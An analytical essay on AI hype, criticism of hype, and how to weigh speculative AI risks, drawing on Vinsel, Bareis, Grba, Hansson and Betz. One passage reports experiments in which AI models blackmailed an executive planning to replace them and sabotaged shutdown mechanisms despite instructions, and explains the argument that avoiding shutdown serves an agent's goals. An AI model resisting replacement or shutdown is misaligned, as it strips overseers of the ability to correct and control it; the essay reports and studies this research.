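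In August 2026, an American appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose AI agent acted for customers on Amazon's site. Amazon had relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a customer gives the agent a task, the customer is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Act also requires proof of intent, and Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that no court has yet considered how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes an intrusion.

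So Nordmann was right about the remedy. Nobody has needed a criminal code for machines, and work done in 2007 on how to punish robots would be of little use to a judge today. It was more useful to work on a more ordinary question than the one on Nordmann's list, namely who is responsible for what a machine does. Courts and legislatures do have to decide that, and the question was not premature in 2007. Congress had already answered a modest form of it in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under that statute, which *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) discusses, software can form a binding contract so long as its action is legally attributable to the person who will be bound.

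The example of AI agents came partly true, but that does not support the others. Nobody has stopped ageing, and the 20-to-50-year period given for molecular manufacturing does not begin until 2027. Anyone who cites the AI agents as proof that speculation is worthwhile should count these examples too.

Nordmann's judgement about human-level AI looks worse. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could well prove false, and that it was therefore important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann took this to mean that anything not known to be impossible deserves to be taken seriously. He compared the reasoning to that of creationists, who demand a place for their doctrine because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely, and said Bostrom's subject "remains incredible".

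Nordmann had a point about the reasoning, since ignorance is a poor basis for a plan. But a weak argument for a possibility is not evidence against it. He gave no account of what AI could do in 2007 or how quickly it was changing, so his verdict was no better supported than the claim he attacked. The median date that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey was 2047, three years before Bostrom's limit of 2050.

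A critic who calls a future incredible is saying that the evidence so far does not support it. Because evidence changes, the critic should also say which step lacks support and what would supply it. If Nordmann had written that human-level AI was incredible because no program could yet hold a long conversation, his readers would have known to reconsider the claim once a program could.

*If and Then* says near its end that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking, for example, whether the vision is used to justify research that somebody is already funding. Human-level AI passes that check today. The check is too lenient a test of whether a vision will come true, because investors sometimes fund fantasies, but it does show which visions are already affecting the present.

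### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

The charge of waste has returned in the debate about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Some critics add that such talk advertises the industry's products, a complaint Vinsel makes under the name criti-hype. The claim that it distracts from present harms is a separate, causal claim. It needs evidence that the time spent discussing extinction would otherwise have gone to problems such as biased software or fake pornography, rather than to subjects unrelated to AI.

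In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

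The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were true, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table below shows their effects on those ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of tests.

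| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

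Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to the one distraction would produce, and the only effect clearly distinguishable from zero is an increase in concern. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop did not reappear in the third study, which was larger. The 95 per cent confidence interval there, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight drop in perceived impact but not one of 0.42. However, the third study was not an exact repeat, because its participants rated every statement about immediate harms, while those in the second rated one chosen at random.

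Participants in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result. It tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. It adds that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action. If so, such campaigns may waste their organisers' money, but they are unlikely to distract people from immediate concerns such as their jobs.

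These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop worrying about anything else. They provide almost no evidence against the version that Nordmann and Rip put forward. Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. More importantly, participants rated each risk separately and could rate both highly, whereas a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked some participants to sign a petition, but they base their conclusion on the separate ratings. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

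Evidence about institutions is much less rigorous. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument as the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. They find all this largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, for example over how much effort goes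 into removing bias from training data.

One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. This affiliation is relevant, but the paper's case is weak because its examples show only that present harms still receive attention, not how much more they might have received if nobody had warned of extinction.

Funding figures have the same limitation. In August 2023, three months after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, two organisations that work on present harms. Such work was therefore still being funded, but foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these two grants are weak evidence of how the warnings affected later budgets.

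Legislators and officials have limited time, and a summit can cover only so many subjects. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that international meetings suit global problems, just as climate summits deal with warming and not with the loss of local habitats. They may be right, but their argument does not show what the ministers would otherwise have discussed, or whether they would have met at all. Committee records from before and after the warnings about existential risk would be better evidence, especially if they came from countries where the warnings received different amounts of coverage.

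Following individual careers would show whether research on extinction has drawn people away from AI ethics. The field has lost researchers if the people who now study extinction used to study biased software, but few or none if most of them came from pure mathematics.

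## When does criticism of AI repeat the claims it attacks?

Criticism of AI repeats the claims it attacks when it accepts what a company says its system can do and objects only to the consequences. Suppose a company tells insurers that its software can detect lies from a caller's voice. A critic who warns that insurers will soon read their customers' minds may sound angrier than one who asks how often the software mistakes a nervous caller for a liar, but the first critic has accepted the company's claim that the software works.

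Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for this kind of criticism in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. The critic accepts the seller's claim that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, but presents each promised benefit as a danger. Critics have a reason to do this, since a powerful machine is a more exciting subject than a mediocre one. The seller also gains, because its opponents are now vouching for the product's power.

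Two of Vinsel's examples concern persuasion. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies such as Google turn records of what people do into predictions, sell the predictions to advertisers, and increasingly steer people's behaviour. In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary in which former employees of technology companies criticise the industry, an actor plays the algorithm that controls a teenage boy through his phone. According to UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay published by an arts university in Karlsruhe, Vinsel chose Zuboff because she often repeats bold marketing language uncritically.

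Advertising companies want their clients to think adverts can change what people buy. An advertiser can test this by showing its adverts to a random half of its customers and comparing sales between the two halves. A critic who skips the test may greatly overestimate the companies' power over people. Even if the test shows that the adverts don't work, the companies still collect the data, and people can object to that.

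Accepting the seller's premise can also weaken regulation. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, discusses software marketed as recognising emotions from faces. Much of it assumes that everyone outwardly expresses each feeling in the same way, a theory that psychologists have repeatedly found to be flawed. Sharma found that when American officials discussed the software at all, they mostly treated it as a problem of fairness and bias, but anyone who demands that it work equally well for every ethnic group has already accepted that it could work.

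European campaigners instead challenged the premise that emotion recognition works. The first draft of the EU's AI Act required companies using it to do little more than notify people and protect their data. Campaigners objected that this would legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis. The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with exemptions for law enforcement.

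### Studying technologies that barely exist

In 2024 Vinsel also argued that researchers who say they care about suffering keep writing about "barely existing" technologies and neglect the dull ones that are hurting people now. Neil Selwyn, who studies technology in education at Monash University, summarises the argument in *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post republished by the National Education Policy Center (NEPC), an American research centre. On this account, a new product launch gives critics something to be offended by, and writing about it brings them citations, book contracts and grants. Vinsel wants researchers to start with a known hardship, such as unsafe housing or insecure work, and only then ask what part technology plays in it.

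His model is a study by Julia Ticona, who recruited precarious workers in phone shops and petrol stations and learned how they used their phones to find and keep work. Ticona found that these workers had access to technology, and that this access tied them to a labour market that profits from inequality. A researcher who had started from the latest gig-work app might have concluded that they lacked access.

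Selwyn admits that the complaint applies to him. He has been tempted to add to the criticism of emotion detection and brain-wave headbands in classrooms, which by his account hardly any schools use. He also says that online exam monitoring prompted a burst of articles during the pandemic, though most universities never adopted it. He gives no figures for either claim, and a survey of schools would be more convincing than his impression. If he is right, the earlier education stories about eye-tracking and compulsory microchips drew attention to practices that are rare in real classrooms.

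However, a technology can stop being "emerging" fairly quickly. Selwyn's examples of hyped technologies include facial recognition, but Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, discuss it as a cause of false arrests. They cite *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that the programs made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru were early critics, but they measured what the products did instead of repeating the sellers' claims.

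### Answering a plan before anyone carries it out

The best reply to Vinsel is that critics often have to respond to what companies intend, because waiting for the harm means responding too late. An insurer that has dismissed its clerks, rewritten its contracts and closed its training scheme cannot easily go back. It is easiest to object while the plan is still a proposal, which is also when there is least evidence.

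Selwyn considers this reply and doubts that critics deserve the credit when a bad product fails to spread. He thinks many education companies never meant to build their product at scale and were selling the idea of it to investors. In that case, a furious article about the idea gives them free publicity. He may be right about some headbands, but it's hard to see how a critic could know in advance which companies don't plan to build at scale.

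Blix and Glimmer go further and argue that a false claim can do harm even if it never comes true. When a company announces that software will soon replace its staff, the announcement serves as an advertisement to investors and a threat to the staff. Clerks who believe they are replaceable may accept lower pay, whether or not the software is any good. So Blix and Glimmer want critics to take "the lies and the ads seriously", as evidence of what powerful people are trying to do. They think the usual response, calling the claim hype, mainly helps investors avoid bad investments.

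This is a strong argument about bluffs, but capability still matters. Blix and Glimmer expect companies to follow IKEA and fast fashion by selling somewhat worse work for much less money. That requires software that does the work tolerably well. If the software paid the wrong people every week, the insurer would have to rehire its clerks, probably on better terms. Blix and Glimmer rely on the comparison with furniture and clothes and give no wage figures, which would show whether the threat has worked.

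In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf says critics should ask both whether a proposed future is a good one and whether the technology works. He discusses armed drones that a technology entrepreneur wants to sell for border control, and argues that a faulty one would be a disaster of its own. A critic can ask both questions without criti-hype by keeping her points separate. She can report that the company plans to settle all its customers' claims by software, argue that this would leave them with nobody to appeal to, and add that the company has not yet shown the software can do this.

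Jascha Bareis, a political scientist at the University of Fribourg, told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, that anyone who criticises a sensational story also draws attention to it, and that this takes attention away from older problems. A critic can answer Vinsel's complaint by getting the facts right, but that doesn't answer this one. If any mention of a claim helps to spread it, then even accurate criticism does so, including criticism of hype.

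### Are warnings of extinction criti-hype?

UMBAU's essay applies Vinsel's word "criti-hype" to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The essay calls the letter's central claim nonsense, arguing that ChatGPT is a text generator with no idea what it is doing. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* likewise presents talk of AI doom as coming from people with something to sell.

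Vinsel's description fits some warnings. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, predicted AI smarter than any human within about two years. A campaigner who quotes that prediction as proof of danger repeats a seller's claim but presents the outcome as bad instead of good.

The charge of repeating company marketing fits the main arguments less well, because they are older than the companies. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, traces the idea of a machine that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence to Jack Good, a wartime codebreaker who wrote about it in the 1960s. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Neither could have copied the idea from OpenAI's marketing, and if anyone borrowed it, the companies more probably did.

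So the arguments need an answer on their merits. Grba, an artist and scholar, tries to give one, and so do Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items, removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and analysed the remaining 81. They conclude that the futures in these papers are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. The phrase is David Brock's, and it refers to problems that it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

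### Vague terms and missing steps

Both critiques object to vague terms. Grba points out that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, let alone of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and that Bostrom's "technological maturity" and "humanity's long-term potential" are even vaguer. Bareis and colleagues found that many authors begin by discussing AI and switch to AGI when consciousness comes up, without explaining how a machine would become conscious. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly argues that human-like descriptions of software help create the misunderstandings that hype depends on.

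The objection defeats any argument that depends on the vague word. If a scenario says that software will wake up and then resent its owners, a reader can fairly ask what "wake up" means and why resentment would follow. But many scenarios don't need such a word. An insurer's software that keeps paying claims after being told to stop is dangerous whether or not it is conscious or generally intelligent. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that a few of their 81 papers avoid the vague word and examine which human rights a system could violate, however clever it is.

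Grba argues that without a precise definition of AGI, nobody can reliably predict when it will arrive or what it will do. The same reasoning applies to predictions that it won't arrive, yet he uses the lack of a definition to dismiss only one side's forecasts.

The most useful finding in *AI going rogue?* is that almost none of the 81 papers reviewed discussed the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which AI development depends. The papers assumed that capabilities would keep growing. A scenario that doesn't account for its electricity supply is incomplete, and readers should ask for the missing step. Bareis and colleagues also object to the probabilities that many authors attach to catastrophe. One author put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 per cent and assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Readers may mistake such a number for a measurement.

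But the review's findings apply only to the papers it covered. Bareis and colleagues chose indexed journals in the hope of finding rigorous arguments, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their search terms included "existential risk" and "human extinction", so they could easily have missed a technical paper that tested whether models obey instructions. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which does cover computing power and investment, appeared after the search. The 81 papers may well be as weak as Bareis and colleagues say, which would show that the arguments in them are poor. Concluding that the scenarios themselves are implausible would require evidence about AI, as Nordmann's verdict on human-level AI does.

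Grba's complaint about science fiction has a similar gap, since an idea can come from a novel and still be true. He is persuasive, though, when he says that fiction makes some ideas canonical at the expense of others. Researchers who grew up on stories about robot rebellions might well overlook less dramatic dangers, and one could check this by comparing the risks they study with the incidents that occur. Grba also suggests that the taste for science fiction among scientists and engineers may signal an insensitivity to the real world, but his source is a BBC interview with the novelist Neal Stephenson, and he would surely not accept that standard of evidence from Bostrom.

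### What money and motives can prove

Much of the criticism concerns funding. Grba reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, gave about $412.5 million for research on AI risks between 2012 and 2024. Technology entrepreneurs also supported Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute. Grba adds that leading AI companies warn of disaster and then propose that only companies with strong internal controls, meaning themselves, should receive a licence to build AGI. Such warnings make a product sound powerful and might keep out competitors.

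If all of this is true, it explains why a company might issue the warning, but the company would have the same reason whether the danger were real or imaginary. A firm that sells fraud detection profits when insurers fear fraud, but its profit doesn't make fraud any rarer, and an insurer has to examine insurance claims to learn how common fraud is.

Motives matter when people have to take somebody's word. If a laboratory says an unreleased model is too dangerous to show anyone, outsiders can't check the claim, so the laboratory's interest in seeming powerful is a good reason for caution. Motives matter much less once a laboratory publishes an experiment that others can repeat.

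Money also influences which questions people study. With $412.5 million available, more people will write about AI risk, and most of them will probably be people who already took it seriously. Counting worried experts or their papers is therefore a poor way to judge the size of the danger, though the money doesn't make the arguments in those papers any better or worse.

Anyone who argues from motive also has to explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill, which Bareis and colleagues cite as an example of existential-risk thinking in politics, would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Perhaps the companies wanted the prestige of building something dangerous without the rules, or perhaps they just disliked liability, but neither explanation of their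 motives helps anyone estimate the risk.

Bareis and colleagues end with a checklist that has readers consider whether authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. Readers can reasonably ask this about everyone, including Bareis and colleagues. Bareis co-founded a research group called Hype Studies, so he has a professional interest in hype being common, and a German federal ministry paid for the review. Nobody should reject the review on those grounds, or reject a philosopher's work because the philosopher's salary came from a Facebook fortune.

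Critics who focus on AI's present harms also take money from technology companies. UMBAU's essay mentions that Microsoft funded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In 2019 the institute said that emotion recognition rested on shaky foundations, when Microsoft was among the companies selling it. A reader who judged the institute by its funding would have expected it to support the technology, and would have missed a sound criticism.

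### Confident denials

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance or capability that lacks rigorous support from experiment or theory, a definition both sides could accept. It was meant for boasts, but "this software will never do that" is also a claim about capability. Tech Policy Press' *Future Fatigue* similarly treats faith in a market crash and faith in AGI as ways of letting an imagined ending get in the way of work on the present.

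Grba makes this sort of denial about Bostrom when he writes that there is "no reason to believe" that software built to pursue a fixed goal could form the concept of domination by itself and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. He cites no experiment or theorem for this. He also misses Bostrom's argument, which does not require domination to be an ultimate purpose. Bostrom argues that some means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, would be useful to agents with very different goals. Software assigned to clear a backlog of claims cannot do so after somebody turns it off, so avoiding shutdown would serve its goal even if it had no concept of power. Grba describes a version of this argument on the previous page, where he discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and finds part of it plausible.

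Researchers began to test such behaviour directly at about the time Grba's paper appeared. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional firm. The models had ordinary business goals, then read that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, though nobody had told them to protect themselves. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple tasks in a computer environment that was due to shut down. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task, even when they were instructed not to interfere with it.

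Neither experiment shows a machine seeking to rule anyone. Lynch and colleagues designed their scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way out, and they knew of no such case in real use. The models' behaviour also depended on whether they treated the situation as real. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the events were real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A model may also avoid a shutdown simply because its training rewarded finishing tasks. Many steps in Bostrom's path to a world takeover remain unsupported. But it is no longer tenable to say there is "no reason to believe" the first step, that software with an ordinary goal may resist the people in charge of it.

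Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people see AI, but it published its code, so a critic who doubts its result can rerun the test.

Blix and Glimmer are as categorical as Grba. They list "plotting and scheming" among what people wrongly attribute to language models, and argue that a model cannot tell words from the world. They may be right if scheming requires an inner intention, and no test of behaviour will settle that, though the executive in the story would still have received the blackmail. But if scheming means working covertly against instructions, we can observe whether a model does it, and an argument about the nature of truth can't rule it out.

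The guests in Hendrix's discussion also make confident claims. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist, rejects the idea that AI will take everyone's jobs, because AI needs people to train it. It does, but the people who train claims-processing software need not be the clerks it replaces, and there may be far fewer of them. Andreu Belsunces, a sociologist and another founder of Hype Studies, says that AI cannot deliver the profits it promises, a forecast that company accounts will test. He also says that almost half of American GDP in 2025 depended on AI or was related to it. Spending on AI was a small fraction of that year's GDP of about $30 trillion, so his criticism of hype made the industry look many times larger than it was. He was speaking in an interview, and probably meant the growth in GDP.

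*AI going rogue?* makes a similar slip. It says, without citing a source, that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to American policy. But Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

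A denial can meet a higher standard than these. In one of the 81 papers, David Thorstad doubts that machines will improve themselves explosively. His reasons include the slowing pace at which chips improve, the falling productivity of research, and the physical limits on making transistors smaller. Anyone with current figures on chips and research output can check whether he is right.

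## Which possibilities deserve to be taken seriously?

Even after the bad arguments on both sides are rejected, someone has to decide which possible futures are worth time and money. Hansson and Gregor Betz, a philosopher who writes about climate prediction, have each proposed a way to make that decision without probabilities.

### Reasoning from "could"

A mere possibility argument, in Hansson's sense, draws a conclusion about what to do from the bare fact that something could happen. It comes in two forms:

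- Negative: doing A could lead to B, and B would be bad, so nobody should do A.
- Positive: doing A could lead to B, and B would be good, so somebody should do A.

An example of the negative form is "AI could wipe out humanity, so companies should stop building it", and an example of the positive form is "AI could cure every disease, so governments should help companies build it faster". The speaker may have better reasons, but as stated, both arguments rely only on the outcome being possible.

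Such an argument can be sound. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when somebody warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still put it down, since he would lose only a moment's amusement. Hansson contrasts this with a call to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, on the grounds that they might prove toxic after years of use. That argument is much weaker, because the devices might also treat diseases better than existing drugs do. Most decisions about AI are more like the second case, since giving up a useful technology nearly always deprives somebody of a benefit.

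Sometimes a speaker can replace "could" with a figure. A smoker who is told that cigarettes could kill him may reply that he has read the same about eggs and milk in the newspapers. The speaker can answer that smoking kills about half of smokers prematurely, while the dangers of eggs and milk are quite uncertain. Hansson is mainly interested in cases where nobody has such a figure.

People can invent mere possibility arguments without limit. Almost any action might start a quarrel that grows into a war, so the possibility of war is usually no reason to prefer one action to another. In 1969 some people called for precautions against "polywater", a supposed form of water that would spread until it had replaced all the natural water on Earth. Scientists soon showed that it did not exist. As Hansson points out in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), there was no obvious reason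 to single out polywater from all the other chemical doomsdays people could have imagined. He adds that when only one side of a dispute has money or strong feelings, the public may hear only the possibilities that suit that side, and may conclude that no others exist.

### Two tests

Hansson's two tests both involve building a rival argument from possibility and checking whether it is any weaker than the original. In the test of alternative effects, the rival argument concerns a different effect of the same action. Against a negative argument it goes like this:

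1. Doing A could lead to B, which would be bad.
2. If people do A, a good outcome C is no less plausible than B.
3. Achieving C matters at least as much as avoiding B.
4. So the possibility of B is no reason to avoid A.

In his own version, Hansson goes further and concludes that people should do A, but he admits in a note that if B and C matter equally, they merely cancel out.

Hansson's example is a flying robot the size of an insect. Opponents say armies could use it to attack. Supporters can reply that armies could also use it to gather intelligence, and that countries with reliable intelligence about one another may be less likely to fight. Opponents may then bring up terrorists, and supporters may answer that terrorists would find it harder to hide. Hansson values the test because it makes people examine the assumptions behind their arguments, and he does not decide which side is right.

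In the test of alternative causes, the rival argument concerns what would happen without the action:

1. Doing A could lead to B, which would be bad.
2. If people do not do A, B or something equally bad is no less plausible.
3. So the possibility of B is no reason to avoid A.

Critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide" between people who had access to it and people who did not. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could have this effect, including whatever researchers would work on instead of nanotechnology.

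Both tests also apply to hopes, with good and bad outcomes swapped. Supporters of nanotechnology said that it could make desalination cheap, but nobody knew whether the solution would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else. Hansson concludes that, without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would achieve this, the hope was a reason to support research in general, not nanotechnology in particular. An AI company that asks for public money because AI could bring clean water to everyone also needs such an outline.

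### A claim about hiring, step by step

In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a longer procedure:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make each argument more specific or to refute it.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are.
5. Choose an action that people could still defend afterwards, whichever possibility comes true.

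Someone might argue that employers should not use AI hiring tools because the tools could shut a class of people out of work. But possibilities that favor using the tools are also easy to find. They could give a chance to people whom prejudiced recruiters turn away, or let a small firm consider every applicant instead of the first fifty.

The next step is to look for scientific evidence. Hansson's discussion of the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism shows what to look for. Researchers found that autism was equally common in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody could describe a plausible mechanism by which the vaccine would cause it. For hiring tools, researchers could submit pairs of applications that differ in one respect, such as age, and compare the tool's choices with those of human recruiters. They could also look for a mechanism. One possible mechanism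 is that many employers buy the same model, which gives an applicant the same low score wherever she applies. This makes the original claim more specific, since it now says that many employers use one model and all reject the same people.

The general claim that AI hiring tools could shut a class of people out of work fails the test of alternative causes, because this could also happen without AI. Human recruiters already exclude people because of their age, accent or address. Anyone who objects to the tools on this ground has to show that the tools would make exclusion worse.

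The specific version does better, as some invented figures show. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten rely on one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 30 per cent.

Real recruiters share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent. But even if each recruiter rejected 60 per cent of applicants with a long gap in their employment history, only about 6 in 1,000 of those applicants would fail everywhere, provided that the recruiters decided separately. The difference between separate recruiters and a shared model disappears only when nearly every recruiter rejects nearly everyone in a group, as employers in many professions once did with married women. Employers who share a model, however, would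 not all reject the same people if they set different pass marks. So the result of the test depends on facts about recruiters and software that can be checked.

The specific version also has to pass the test of alternative effects. A shared model could favour a group as consistently as it could reject one. But a person can usually take only one job, so a tenth offer is worth much less to her than a first. If the model gives some applicants ten offers and others none, the losers lose more than the winners gain, even if every employer hires as many people as before. Only winners whom every recruiter used to reject would gain as much as the losers lose. A shared model also lets its maker correct a fault for all ten employers at once, which is a good reason to inspect the model instead of banning it. The argument therefore still holds, but with a narrower conclusion than it had at first.

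For the fourth step, Hansson gives three marks of a serious possibility: it is new, it has no limit in space or time, and it interferes with a complex system that is in balance. Experience is a poor guide to something new, and damage that spreads without limit or upsets a complex system may be hard to repair. The hiring possibility has these marks to a moderate degree. Shared standards such as school examinations have long kept the same people out of many jobs, but no single recruiter has ever screened applicants for thousands of firms. The harm could cross borders, but employers can switch the model off. The labour market is complex, and the problem may go unnoticed because employers never find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. By comparison, software that copied itself between computers and that nobody could delete would have all three marks.

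The last step, which Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, is to imagine looking back on the decision from each possible future. The person deciding judges it by her present values and by what she knew when she made it. She should choose an option that is morally acceptable from all these viewpoints. In one of Hansson's examples, someone can either have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she gets nothing, but she can still defend her choice.

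Suppose a regulator is deciding what to do about the shared model. If it leaves the model alone and the model shuts people out, the regulator will have to admit that it knew of the danger and did not look. If it bans a model that would have been fair, it will have left applicants to recruiters it knew were prejudiced. It could instead allow the model on condition that employers interview a random sample of the people the model rejects. The regulator could probably defend this choice whether or not the model turned out to be fair, as long as the interviews are cheap and employers act on what they learn. Someone who cares more about the burden on small firms might disagree, and the procedure does not settle disputes about values.

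Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls symmetry arguments of this kind weak and preliminary, because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. In the hiring example, once somebody has measured how often the model and the recruiters reject the same people, those figures should replace the reasoning about what could happen.

### Verified, falsified and open possibilities

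*Varieties of Possibility* (Betz, 2009) describes a dilemma about the burden of proof, between "modal inductivism" and "modal falsificationism". An inductivist counts a future as possible only once somebody has shown that it is, and so ignores every danger that nobody has studied yet. A falsificationist counts every future as possible until somebody has shown that it is not, and so in 1969 would have had to plan for polywater, a supposed form of water that had not yet been disproved.

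Betz avoids the dilemma by dividing possibilities into several kinds. As Curry (2019), a climate scientist, explains, he takes "possible" to mean consistent with the relevant background knowledge. Somebody verifies a possibility by showing that it is consistent with this knowledge, and falsifies it by showing that it is not. A possibility that somebody has put forward but nobody has verified or falsified remains open. In practice, the three statuses allow an author to do different things:

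| Status | What an author may do | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Say that it could happen, and ask planners to allow for it | Most large employers in a city buy the same screening model |
| Falsified | Leave it out of plans unless the background knowledge changes | A model rejects people for a trait that nothing in its data reflects |
| Open | Propose it for research, without calling it possible or impossible | People whom a shared model rejects never find work again |

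A verified possibility need not be likely. Verification is still demanding, because every assumption behind the outcome has to fit the background knowledge as well. Betz warns against taking for granted that a model of a complex system, such as a climate model, can verify possibilities about that system. The same caution applies to a detailed AI scenario. If its author assumes that data centres will grow tenfold, the outcome is open until somebody has checked that power stations could supply them.

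Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court before it opened because they feared it would destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that particles from space with the same or higher energies hit the planet all the time without destroying it. This known fact falsified the possibility the opponents feared, so nobody had to estimate its probability.

Genetic engineering shows how people can deal with an open possibility. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments in modifying DNA, researchers voluntarily postponed some experiments because they did not know the risks. They studied the risks, agreed at a conference in February 1975 that they could manage them, and resumed work with safeguards. Hansson complains that some activists still described the effects as largely unknown more than four decades later. Anyone who calls a possibility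 open should therefore say what evidence would settle the question.

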